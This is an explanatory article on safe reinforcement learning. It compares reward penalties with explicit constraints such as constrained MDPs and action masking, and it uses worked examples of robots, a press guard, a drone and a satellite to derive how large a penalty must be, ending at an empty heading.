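# Penalising unsafe actions or forbidding them: implicit and explicit constraints in reinforcement learning

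## Two ways to rule out an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to events, such as delivering a parcel or winning a game. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play games, steer robots, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. In many of these settings, some outcomes are unacceptable no matter how much reward they would lead to. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep the agent away from such outcomes.

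The designer can make the unsafe outcome score so badly that an agent seeking the best score avoids it, or can leave the score alone, state the limit separately and enforce it by another mechanism. The scoring approach needs only an ordinary learning algorithm. Whether it is as reliable as a separate limit depends on how large a part chance plays, how much risk the designer will accept, how many objectives there are, and whether the agent has finished learning.

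### A robot and a stairwell

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

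Suppose a robot carries parcels from a store room to an office on the far side of a stairwell. Its states are its positions, plus one for lying at the foot of the stairs. From the store room, it can take the corridor round the building and reach the office on its sixth step. It can also take a short cut along the open edge of the stairwell. On the second step of the short cut, it reaches the office with probability 0.9, and its wheels slip and it falls with probability 0.1. A delivery earns 10 and everything else earns 0. The run ends with a delivery or a fall.

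A policy is a rule that fixes, for each state, which action the agent takes, or with what probability it takes each one. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two purposes of the discount factor γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run could go on forever, and it gives more weight to rewards that come soon. It can also be read as a belief that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the return from taking the corridor is 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. The return from the short cut is 10 × 0.9 = 9 if the robot stays upright and zero if it falls, for an average of 8.1.

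These averages are what the field calls values. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value that any policy can reach, in every state at once, and the agent can read it off from the optimal action values Q\*, which satisfy

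Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the next state s′. In each state the agent picks the action with the highest Q\*. A problem with finitely many states and actions always has at least one optimal policy that never randomises.

The robot's optimal policy is therefore to take the short cut, which has an expected return of 8.1, against 5.9 for the alternative, even though the robot falls down the stairs in one run out of ten. This happens without any malfunction, because the reward function gives a fall the same reward as an undelivered parcel.

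The discount factor also affects which route the robot takes. With γ = 1, the corridor is worth 10 and the short cut 9, so the robot goes the long way round even though the designer has specified nothing about safety. Murphy illustrates the effect of discounting with a row of five positions and a reward of 1 at one end. At γ = 0, only the last move before the goal has any value. At γ = 1, every move has the same value, since the agent can always reach the goal eventually. At γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the shortest path. Designers usually want this preference, but it also makes the stairwell more attractive to the robot.

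### More than one reward

Instead of a single score, a designer with several objectives can give the robot a reward vector at each step, with one number for each objective. Each policy then has a value vector. Suppose the robot's second objective is to avoid falls, with a reward of −1 for each fall. The short cut has the value vector (8.1, −0.09) and the corridor has (5.9, 0). A third route, which adds a needless loop to the corridor and delays delivery to the eighth step, has (4.8, 0).

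*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual way of comparing such vectors. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The plain corridor dominates the corridor with the loop. Neither the plain corridor nor the short cut dominates the other, because the corridor is safer and the short cut is faster. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors that no other policy dominates, so among these three routes it contains the vectors for the plain corridor and the short cut.

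To choose between the short cut and the corridor, designers often use scalarisation, a rule that turns the vector into one number. The simplest such rule is a weighted sum. If the designer weights the safety objective 30 times as heavily as the delivery objective, the short cut scores 8.1 − 30 × 0.09 = 5.4, which is lower than the corridor's score.

### Subtracting points or removing the choice

That weighted sum is also the clearest example of an implicit constraint, a safety requirement that the designer expresses only through rewards. The designer subtracts a penalty, here 30, whenever the robot falls, and lets the robot maximise the return as before.

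| Route | Chance of a fall | Value, no penalty | Value, penalty 20 | Value, penalty 30 | Expected discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 0.1 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 0.09 |
| Corridor | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Corridor with loop | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |

The robot still takes the short cut with a penalty of 20, but not with a penalty of 30. Whether a penalty is large enough depends on the rest of the reward. If the office doubles the reward for a delivery from 10 to 20, the short cut again scores higher, by 13.5 to 11.8, even with the penalty of 30.

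Designers often find the size of a penalty by trial and error. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the designer of an agent that controls a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power output and a negative reward for each step in which farmers go short of water. The designer then runs the agent, looks at what it does, and changes the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this is a "semi-blind manual process", since the designer sees only the policies produced by the numbers tried.

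An explicit constraint is enforced by its own mechanism, separate from the reward. The simplest version removes the short cut from the robot's list of actions in the store room. The robot then takes the corridor however large the reward for a delivery, because there is no other way to the office.

A less blunt version, and the one that dominates the research literature, is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a monograph of 1999. It adds to the ordinary process a cost c(s, a), separate from the reward, and a limit d. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π, and J_c(π) for its expected discounted cost, the sum of the costs c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … averaged over runs. The problem is then to

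maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

When there are several costs, each has its own limit. For the robot, the cost is 1 if it falls and 0 otherwise. The short cut has an expected cost of 0.09, so it is forbidden if d = 0. If d = 0.1, it is within the limit and the robot takes it. The number d is a risk budget, the most expected cost the designer will accept, and the robot maximises reward within it.

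Kushwaha and colleagues write that combining reward and cost in a weighted sum requires tuning and does not guarantee that the agent satisfies the constraint. They also note that one can encode a limit that must hold at every step by giving any violation a heavy penalty and sending the agent to a failure state it cannot leave. These remarks seem to conflict, but both can be right if the kind of requirement and the size of the penalty determine which one applies.

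### Other uses of the two words

Some authors use "implicit" and "explicit" for a different distinction. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Pressurized Water Reactor Optimization*, Seurin and Shirvan (2024) train a program to arrange fuel assemblies in a reactor core. They call a constraint explicit when the designer can satisfy it by masking actions (taking the offending ones off the list), by random replacement, or by the way the problem is built. For example, every pattern their program generates has 89 fuel assemblies by construction. They handle implicit constraints, which nobody can settle in advance, with a penalty in the reward.

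*Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) calls a constraint explicit if it has a formula that the agent can check for each action, as with storage capacity. An implicit constraint, such as a limit on network delay, has no accurate formula, so the agent must model or learn it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the terms the same way.

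Both distinctions concern what the designer knows beforehand, whereas the distinction between a penalty and a separate limit concerns how the designer enforces the requirement. A constraint can therefore be implicit in one sense and explicit in the other. Suppose a designer trains a model to predict network delay and blocks any action for which the predicted delay is too high. The constraint is implicit in Liu and colleagues' sense, but explicit in the sense of the stairwell example, because the limit is separate from the reward and has its own mechanism.

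### What a safety requirement can ask for

"Keep the robot out of the stairwell" could mean that the robot must never fall, that it may fall with at most a stated probability, or that it must not fall even while it is learning. How penalties compare with separate limits depends on which meaning is intended.

Some limits must never be exceeded, so meeting them on average is not enough. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. In a CMDP, this is the case d = 0. Costs are never negative, so the expected cost can be zero only if the probability of failure is zero. Penalties work best in this case. The robot in the building has a risk-free route, and once the penalty is large enough, the optimal robot behaves as if the short cut did not exist.

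*Fail with at most a given probability.* A spacecraft has no landing that is certain to succeed, and its designers may ask only that the probability of a crash stay below some small number. There are many ways to write such a requirement, and they are not interchangeable. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven formulations of safety constraints. Four of them limit an average or a probability:

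- the expected total cost of a run;
- the expected number of visits to unsafe states;
- the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the run;
- the expected cost at each step.

The other three constraints must hold with probability one. One caps the total cost of a run, and the other two cap the cost of each step, with a limit that is either fixed or changes over time. These constraints give more safety but usually less reward.

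Wachi and colleagues then show how the formulations relate. A cap on the total can be turned into a cap on each step by tracking the unspent budget, because the total stays within budget exactly when no step uses more than what is left. They also show that the expected number of visits to unsafe states is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit, so a limit on the expected number is more cautious. Suppose that a robot scrapes the wall in one run out of a hundred, but twenty times in that run. Its probability of scraping the wall in a run is 0.01 and its expected number of scrapes per run is 0.2, so it would meet a limit of 0.05 on the probability but exceed the same limit on the expected number.

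The result about visits holds only without discounting, but the usual CMDP discounts costs. With γ = 0.9, a fall after fifty steps adds only about 0.005 to the expected cost, so a policy that is certain to fall at that point satisfies a limit of 0.01. A probability limit that applies to each step separately can also allow frequent failures over a long run. A robot that is safe with probability 0.99 at every step, independently, fails in 63% of hundred-step runs.

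In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) sort requirements into three levels: safety that the system guarantees, safety that holds with a stated probability, and safety that the system merely encourages. They put both the penalty term and the limit on expected cost on the lowest level. A separate constraint is therefore not automatically stronger than a penalty, and much depends on what the constraint requires.

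It is hard to choose a penalty that produces a particular permitted probability of failure. The robot takes the short cut on every run with a penalty of 20 and never takes it with a penalty of 30, so a designer who would accept falls in five runs out of a hundred gets them in either ten or none.

The agent has an optimal policy only at the end of training, if learning goes well, but it also needs to avoid failures during training. Kushwaha and colleagues define the field's goal as satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". Brunke and colleagues give the practical reason that failures during learning break expensive hardware. Penalties are at a disadvantage here because a robot that starts with no knowledge of the building learns about the penalty by falling down the stairs, and it may need several falls to estimate how often its wheels slip. If the designer removes the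 short cut before training starts, the robot cannot take it and fall.

A limit on expected cost does not have that advantage, because the agent usually has to learn the costs as well. Wachi and colleagues tabulate which algorithms have a proof of safety during training, which have one only for the finished policy, and which have none. They list eighteen algorithms that learn by acting in the environment under a limit on expected total cost, and one of these has a guarantee that covers training. Seven of the eight that work under a fixed limit on every step have such a guarantee.

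## What "worse than any alternative" has to mean

Once training is over and the agent follows an optimal policy, there is a short argument that a penalty works as well as a prohibition:

1. The designer gives the unsafe action a lower reward than any alternative open to the agent.
2. The unsafe action is therefore dominated, because the agent has something better to do.
3. An agent that maximises reward never takes a dominated action.
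4. So the agent never takes the unsafe action.

In line 1, "reward" most naturally means the number the agent receives at that step. In line 3 it has to mean the return, because that is what an optimal agent maximises. An action can have the lowest reward at its step and still begin the run with the highest return, so line 2 does not follow unless line 1 is also about returns.

Line 3 also assumes that the agent maximises exactly, with correct values for all its actions. An agent with wrong estimates may take an inferior action however well the designer has chosen the rewards. This is a separate learning problem, and it can arise even where the argument is sound. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that a large enough penalty makes every optimal controller safe in deterministic systems where failure comes within a bounded time once it is unavoidable. They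 add that their analysis breaks down when a neural network approximates the values, because the values of safe states are then no longer independent of the values of unsafe ones.

### A penalty paid once, a gain that lasts

Suppose that an agent runs a stamping press. With the safety guard in place, the press earns 1 per step. The agent can also run the press hard enough to break the guard off. This costs 10 at that step, and from then on the press earns 5 per step. The −10 is the lowest reward anywhere in the task, but with γ = 0.9 the returns are

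guard on: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

guard off: −10 + 0.9 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = −10 + 45 = 35.

The agent breaks the guard at once and is ahead within four more steps. With a penalty of p, breaking the guard returns 45 − p, so the agent reliably leaves the guard alone only if p is greater than 35. Raising the penalty from 10 to 34 does not change its behaviour, although a broken guard is the worst single event in the task at every penalty in that range.

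The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If γ is below about 0.73, the original penalty of 10 is enough, because the extra earnings lie too far in the future to make up for it. If γ is 0.99, the penalty has to exceed 395. The designer may have chosen γ for reasons unrelated to the guard.

Massiani and colleagues prove their main result for failures that end the run. They remark that it extends to failures after which the agent continues, if the penalty also outweighs the total reward the agent can collect afterwards. Discounting keeps that total finite, so a large enough penalty still exists.

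### When staying safe is what costs

In the press example the agent fails because it gains reward by failing, but an agent can also fail because staying safe keeps reducing its reward. Suppose that a drone has to hover over a site indefinitely, with a reward of −1 per step for the energy it uses and a discount factor of 0.9. A crash ends the run with a reward of −5, the lowest for any single event in the task. Hovering forever returns −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so the optimal drone crashes immediately. The penalty for a crash has to exceed 10 before hovering becomes the better choice.

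Designers may penalise every step simply to make the agent finish quickly. Suppose the drone can stop these penalties by landing on a platform. The penalties total about 4.7 if the platform is six steps away and about 5.2 if it is seven steps away. The drone therefore lands if the platform is within six steps and crashes if it is further off. A designer who tests only short flights would not see it crash.

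Massiani and colleagues analyse a similar case in which a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the ledge, it earns 1 per unit of time while it falls. From some positions, an agent that faces no penalty does best by driving off. They also observe that when safe behaviour earns negative rewards, a more far-sighted agent can need a larger penalty. In the drone example, hovering returns −2 with γ = 0.5, so a crash at −5 is a sufficient deterrent. With γ = 0.99, hovering returns −100, so the drone does better by crashing.

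### Three senses of "dominated"

In the weakest sense, the unsafe action u is worse than any alternative in state s if its immediate reward is lower, so that r(s, u) < r(s, a) for every alternative a. Breaking the guard and crashing the drone both meet this condition, but an optimal agent still does both. The condition rules out an action only for an agent with γ = 0, or in a task where actions have no effect on what happens later.

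An unsafe action also does not need to have a worse immediate reward than the alternatives. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time. They count a state as unsafe if every sequence of actions from it leads to a violation, so the unsafe action here is the one that brought the car up to that speed. That action may have earned a higher immediate reward than any alternative. If the collision comes three steps later with a penalty of 100, and the discount factor is 0.9, the penalty subtracts 72.9 from the action's return, which can be enough to rule it out.

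In a stronger sense, u is dominated if it leads to a worse return whatever the agent does next, which means that Q\*(s, u) < Q\*(s, a) for some safe action a. Q\* already assumes the best possible behaviour after the action, so nothing the agent does later can make up for choosing u. This sense supports the conclusion for every agent that has one reward and maximises its expected return exactly, provided Q\* is calculated with the discount factor the agent actually uses. The argument is then valid but close to a tautology, since an optimal action is by definition one with the highest Q\*. The difficulty moves to line 1, because a designer who sets a penalty has to know something about all the return the agent could get after the unsafe action, and all the return it could lose by behaving safely.

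Results about penalties therefore compare values. Thomas and colleagues show that with a suitable penalty, every safe action has a higher optimal value than every unsafe action in the same state. Massiani and colleagues use a stricter condition based on the viability kernel, the set of states from which it is possible to avoid failure forever. In continuous time, the highest value of any state outside the kernel must be lower than the lowest value that the best safe behaviour achieves from any state inside it. This condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because the best unsafe state and the worst safe state may be far apart in the state space.

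For an agent with a reward vector, a policy is worse in the strongest sense if it is dominated, meaning that a single alternative policy has a higher value on every component. The dominated policy then scores lower than that alternative under any scalarisation that rises when every component rises. This includes every weighted sum with non-negative weights that are not all zero, so the designer can tell that the policy is worse without knowing the weights. The alternative must be a single policy, because a policy that is slower than one alternative and uses more energy than another can still be the best compromise.

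Unsafe policies seldom meet this condition, because most of them do better than the safe alternatives on some objective. The corridor does not dominate the short cut past the stairwell, so the robot's choice between them depends on the weights. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that adding safety to the reward vector as another objective does not guarantee safety in general. They state safety as a separate constraint and define dominance only among the policies that satisfy it. Without this restriction, an unsafe policy could dominate a safe one on all the task objectives.

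Some agents need less than this. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) develop algorithms for agents that maximise one reward first, then a second reward among the policies that are best on the first, and so on. If safety comes first, a lower safety value is enough to exclude a policy, whatever it gains on the other rewards. The comparison is still between values over a whole run, not rewards at one step.

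### Ties

The inequalities have to be strict. With a penalty of exactly 35, breaking the guard and leaving it alone both return 10, so both are optimal, and so is any policy that chooses between them at random. An agent that decides by a fair coin toss at every step has about a one in a thousand chance of still having its guard after ten steps.

For this reason Massiani and colleagues call a value function safe only if all of its optimal controllers are safe. In one of their examples, γ is 0.1 and the agent has two actions. The safe action earns nothing, while the unsafe one earns 1 and leads to a penalty of 10 on the next step. Discounting reduces the penalty to 1, which cancels the gain, so an optimal agent may fail with any probability from 0 to 1.

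Ties are common when most rewards are zero. Suppose the parcel robot drops its parcel out of reach. It can get no more reward, so without a penalty, standing still and falling down the stairs both return zero. Massiani and colleagues point out that if the only reward is for success at the task, any penalty above zero separates the two.

A reward vector can also produce ties, because one policy can dominate another while being better on only one objective. If that objective is safety and the weighted sum gives it a weight of zero, the two policies score the same. A policy that is strictly worse on every objective cannot tie in this way.

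### Ending the run at failure

A common remedy is to end the run as soon as the agent fails, and this works for the press. If the run ends when the agent breaks the guard, the agent loses the later reward of 45 and its return is −10, compared with 10 for leaving the guard on. The designer could even drop the penalty, because a return of zero is still worse than 10.

The drone's run already ends when it crashes, which is why crashing is attractive. Ending a run has the same effect on the return as moving the agent to a state where it receives zero reward forever. That lowers the return for a press that would otherwise earn 1 per step, but raises it for a drone that would otherwise lose 1 per step.

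*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes and does nothing, and shows that for a value-maximising agent, death is equivalent to a permanent state with zero reward. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore reverses its behaviour.

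The reversal is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. In a task that never ends, the constant raises every policy's return by the same amount. But if the agent can end the run, the constant adds more to the return of a long run than a short one. Adding 2 to each of the drone's rewards gives hovering a return of 10 and crashing a return of −3.

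*DERAIL* (2020), a set of test tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or from learned rewards, includes a pair of tasks that isolate the effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the run. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending the run early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, so a good score on only one of them may come from the bias.

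The same problem can affect ordinary robotics. In standard benchmarks, a simulated robot that loses its balance stops receiving rewards and starts again. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) uses an inverted pendulum to show that, when rewards can be negative, this rule creates false optima in which the agent ends the run as early as it can. In the paper's view, earlier work had not emphasised this danger enough. The usual remedy is an "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step on which the robot has not fallen. This bonus is itself an implicit constraint, and Thomas and colleagues removed it from their test tasks so that the task reward would not already encode the safety objective.

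Some recent methods end the run after a violation only with a certain probability. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses one called CaT, in which the agent may lose all later reward each time it violates a constraint. The probability of this grows with the severity of the violation, up to a cap. If breaking the guard still brought a penalty of 10 and also carried a probability q of losing the later reward of 45, the expected return would be −10 + 45(1 − q), and the agent would leave the guard alone once q exceeded about 0.56. The method relies on the agent having later reward worth keeping, because an agent whose future rewards are all negative gains by losing them.

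The designer can trap the agent in a bad state instead of ending the run. The table compares the two remedies under the original penalties of 10 and 5.

| What follows the failure | Press: return from breaking the guard | Drone: return from crashing |
|---|---|---|
| Work goes on at 5 per step | 35 | – |
| The run ends | −10 | −5 |
| A trap that costs 0.5 per step | −14.5 | −9.5 |
| A trap that costs 1 per step | −19 | −14 |
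| Safe behaviour, for comparison | 10 | −10 |

Every ending and every trap in the table fixes the problem with the press. For the drone, a trap with a penalty of 0.5 per step is still slightly better than hovering, and only the harsher trap keeps it in the air. A trap therefore doesn't work if it is much milder than the penalties the agent avoids by failing.

A similar condition applies in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which stops each run when its accumulated cost exceeds the limit. The paper proves that, for deterministic problems, the optimal policy is then the same as in the constrained problem, provided the reward for termination is low enough. The drone's −5 is too high, but any value below −10 would be low enough.

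Thomas and colleagues build the condition into their model by treating an unsafe state as a trap that holds the agent for ever and gives it a reward of −C at each step. If this trap replaced the drone's crash penalty, the return from crashing would be −10C, so the drone would keep hovering whenever C was greater than 1. Their simulations do stop at a violation, but rather than zero, the learning algorithm assigns the unsafe state a value of −C/(1 − γ), the return of an agent that stays in the trap for ever.

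## How large the penalty must be when outcomes are certain

The threshold of 1 for the drone's trap came from knowing every reward the drone could earn. A designer often knows much less, perhaps only the highest and lowest rewards in the task and roughly how soon a mistake leads to failure. The designer can still calculate a sufficient penalty from these if every action has a certain outcome and the risk budget is zero.

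### A penalty at every step after failure

Thomas and colleagues derive such a penalty for the trap described above, in which the agent receives −C at every step after a safety violation. Let r_min and r_max be the lowest and highest rewards the agent can receive before a violation. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps, whatever the agent does afterwards.

The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn r_max for H steps, and then it loses C at every step for ever:

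best unsafe return = r_max(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − Cγ^H/(1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever. Even if it receives the lowest reward at every step, its return is

worst safe return = r_min/(1 − γ).

The unsafe return is lower than the safe one exactly when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

When C is this large, every safe action has a higher Q\* than every unsafe action in the same state, so an optimal agent that starts in a safe state never takes an unsafe action. For rewards between 0 and 1, the condition is C > 1/γ^H − 1, which gives the following thresholds.

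| Discount factor γ | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 11 | H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 1,048,575 |

At γ = 0.99, the reward in the trap only has to be slightly below the lowest ordinary reward. At γ = 0.5, a penalty ten steps away is discounted to about a thousandth of its size, so it has to be about a thousand times as large as the rewards it must outweigh. These penalties apply at every step in the trap and add up, so a single penalty at the moment of failure, after which the run ends, would have to be larger. With H = 10, it would have to exceed 10.6 at γ = 0.99, 18.7 at γ = 0.9 and 2,046 at γ = 0.5.

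The table includes H = 11 because H is the number of steps from the state where a violation has become unavoidable in the paper's formal assumption, but from the action that led to that state, one step earlier, in its proof. If a designer knows that a car hits the pedestrian at most ten steps after reaching too high a speed, the exponent should therefore be 11. Using 11 instead of 10 barely changes the penalty at γ = 0.99 but doubles it at γ = 0.5.

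The condition is equivalent to C + r_max > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H. The left side is the drop from the best ordinary reward to the reward in the trap, and the right side is the range of ordinary rewards, magnified by 1/γ^H. Doubling every reward therefore doubles the C required. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 leaves the range unchanged but raises the required C by 1. For the drone, whose only reward before a crash is −1, the range is zero and the formula gives C > 1, as before.

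The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the agent earns the highest reward all the way to the violation, and that the safe alternative earns the lowest reward for ever. In most tasks a smaller penalty would do. But the bound lets the penalty be calculated from four numbers rather than found by trial and error. The agent can observe two of them, the highest and lowest rewards, and the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues recalculates C from the values it has seen so far. In their experiments, they set the other two to γ = 0.99 and H = 10. H is still a guess, though they also tried H = 5 and found that 10 worked slightly better.

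### A penalty paid once

Massiani and colleagues analyse a single penalty p, which the agent receives when it enters the failure set, the states that it must never enter. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. It is usually smaller than the set of non-failure states, because in some of those states failure is already unavoidable. For example, a robot that drives off a shelf is outside the kernel as soon as it starts to fall, even though it has not broken yet. An agent that leaves the kernel cannot return to it before failing.

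When time runs in steps, their condition that leaving the kernel is always worth less than staying takes the form

r_out + γ · (highest value outside) < r_in + γ · (lowest value inside).

Here r_out is the highest reward for any step that ends outside the kernel, and r_in is the lowest reward for any step that stays inside. The values inside the kernel are those of the best safe behaviour. The condition is sufficient because it ensures that no policy that eventually leaves the kernel is optimal. Another policy can copy such a policy until just before it leaves and behave safely from then on. Both collect the same rewards up to that point, and the condition ensures that the safe one collects more afterwards.

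A large enough penalty always brings this condition about, provided there is a limit T on the number of steps between leaving the kernel and failing. The penalty then subtracts at least γ^T · p from the value of every state outside the kernel, so the designer can push those values as low as necessary. The values inside have a floor, because the rewards are bounded and a safe agent never pays the penalty. At some finite penalty, the highest value outside must fall far enough below the lowest value inside. Massiani and colleagues prove that every penalty above the following threshold works:

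p\* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T,

where R is the highest reward outside the kernel and V_min is the lowest value inside it.

This agrees closely with the bound for the trap. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a failure ten steps after the unsafe action (T = 9), V_min is zero in the worst case and the threshold is 19.7, compared with 18.7 for a single penalty in the trap. The threshold is higher by 1 because Massiani and colleagues let the agent collect one last reward on the step at which it fails.

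A penalty far above the threshold does not make the optimal policy worse. The press in the earlier example returns 10 with its guard on, whether the penalty for breaking the guard is 36 or 36 million. Once every optimal policy is safe, a larger penalty only lowers the values of states that the agent never enters. The optimal policies are then the best safe policies, so the penalty and the prohibition lead to the same behaviour. This is the strongest result in favour of implicit constraints, because a designer who cannot calculate p\* can set the penalty well above it.

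Most penalties in optimisation do not have this property. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on algorithms for constrained problems, considers penalties on the amount by which expected cost exceeds its limit. If the penalty is smooth, such as the square of the excess, it typically has to grow without limit before the penalised problem matches the constrained one. This is because the square of a tiny excess is almost nothing, so the agent gains by exceeding the limit slightly. A finite penalty works only for certain penalties with a sharp corner, and only under further conditions. A fixed penalty for failure does not shrink in this way when outcomes are certain, because an agent that leaves the kernel will fail, and the penalty reduces its return, counted from the moment it leaves, by at least γ^T · p.

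### Why a distant failure needs a larger penalty

The factor 1/γ^T makes the threshold grow exponentially with the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues work this out exactly for the robot that earns reward while it falls off its shelf. Time is continuous here, so a reward at time t shrinks by a factor of e^(−t/τ), and a larger τ makes the agent more far-sighted. If the shelf has length L, the robot has speed v and the fall lasts for a time T, the penalty has to exceed

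p\* = τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ))) · e^(T/τ) − τ.

The general formula gives the exact threshold in this example, so with any lower penalty there is some position from which an optimal robot may drive off the shelf. Suppose the robot needs 5 units of time to cross the shelf, and τ = 1. The threshold is then 4.4 for a fall that lasts 1 unit, 14 for 2 units and 295 for 5 units.

For a fall of 1 unit, the threshold is 59 at τ = 0.2, because a very short-sighted robot gives little weight to the impact at the end of the fall. The threshold drops to 4.2 at τ = 1.5, then rises to 5.9 at τ = 100, where the robot gives up more by staying safe, as the far-sighted drone did.

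Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to penalise the earliest point of no return. If two events both mean that failure is certain, and one leads to the other, the penalty should go on the earlier one. In the fall that lasts 5 units, a robot penalised when it hits the floor needs a penalty of 295. If it is penalised when its wheels leave the shelf, 2 is enough, even though it still collects its reward on the way down.

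Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) state in *Viability of Future Actions* that the designer can penalise any signal whose expected discounted total is positive for unsafe policies and zero for safe ones, not just failure itself. To penalise the agent before it fails, the designer has to recognise a point of no return, but the exact boundary of the viability kernel is rarely known. If the designer places this boundary too early, the agent is penalised for entering safe states, and the best safe policy may no longer be optimal. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the designer to specify only the violations, but this requires a larger penalty.

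The exponential growth comes from discounting. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study tasks without discounting in which every run eventually ends. When outcomes are certain, the penalty they find sufficient is the range of rewards multiplied by the length of the longest possible run, so it grows only linearly with that length. A designer can also avoid exponential growth by discounting rewards but not violations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that follows social norms and has separate value functions for rewards and violations. The paper recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations in tasks of limited length, so that a distant but inevitable violation keeps its full weight. A designer who does this, however, has separated safety from the reward and is using an explicit constraint.

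### A satellite with three reward functions

The rest of the reward also affects the threshold, as Massiani and colleagues show with a simplified satellite. The state is the satellite's distance from a planet and its speed towards or away from the planet, and the only control is a thruster that pushes inwards or outwards. The satellite fails if it comes closer than 1 or drifts beyond 15, where it loses radio contact. The task is to settle at a distance of 10, where the forces balance. The paper divides the states into a grid of 401 by 301, sets γ = 0.6 and calculates the values directly, so there is no learning error.

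| Reward function | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the balance point, 0 elsewhere | any above 0 |
| 1 at any distance between 9 and 11, whatever the speed | 111 |
| −1 at speeds of 2 or more, and a further cost for using the thruster | 136 |

The reward in the top row depends only on success. The satellite can reach the balance point from every state in the viability kernel, so the penalty is not strictly necessary. Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose when the best policy without it would satisfy it anyway. A small penalty is still useful for breaking ties.

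Designers rarely use such a sparse reward, because it gives an agent no guidance until the agent happens to succeed. They add smaller rewards for getting close or moving smoothly, which is called reward shaping. But a satellite moving too fast to recover still collects the reward for any distance between 9 and 11 as it passes through. With a penalty of 1, some states outside the kernel are therefore worth more than some inside it. The penalty must be 111 times as large as the reward to prevent this. At γ = 0.6, a penalty of 111 nine steps ahead has the same weight as an immediate penalty of 1.1.

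The reward in the bottom row discourages high speed and fuel use. It raises the threshold because a satellite in trouble has to fire its thruster, and so lose reward, to stay in the kernel. The paper's general advice is that rewards for states inside the kernel and penalties for states outside it never raise the threshold, while rewards outside the kernel and penalties inside it can.

Small penalties for ordinary behaviour cause a related problem in robotics. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) also ends the run with a certain probability after a violation. This reduces the robot's expected rewards and penalties by the same factor. If a violation carries a termination probability of 0.5, a penalty of 2 for excessive power use shrinks to 1, and at a probability of 1 it disappears. High power use and violations tend to occur together,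 so the robot has an incentive to violate constraints when it is using too much power. The paper solves this by making every reward term non-negative, so that the robot receives a bounded reward for low power use instead of a penalty for high power use.

### Where the guarantee stops

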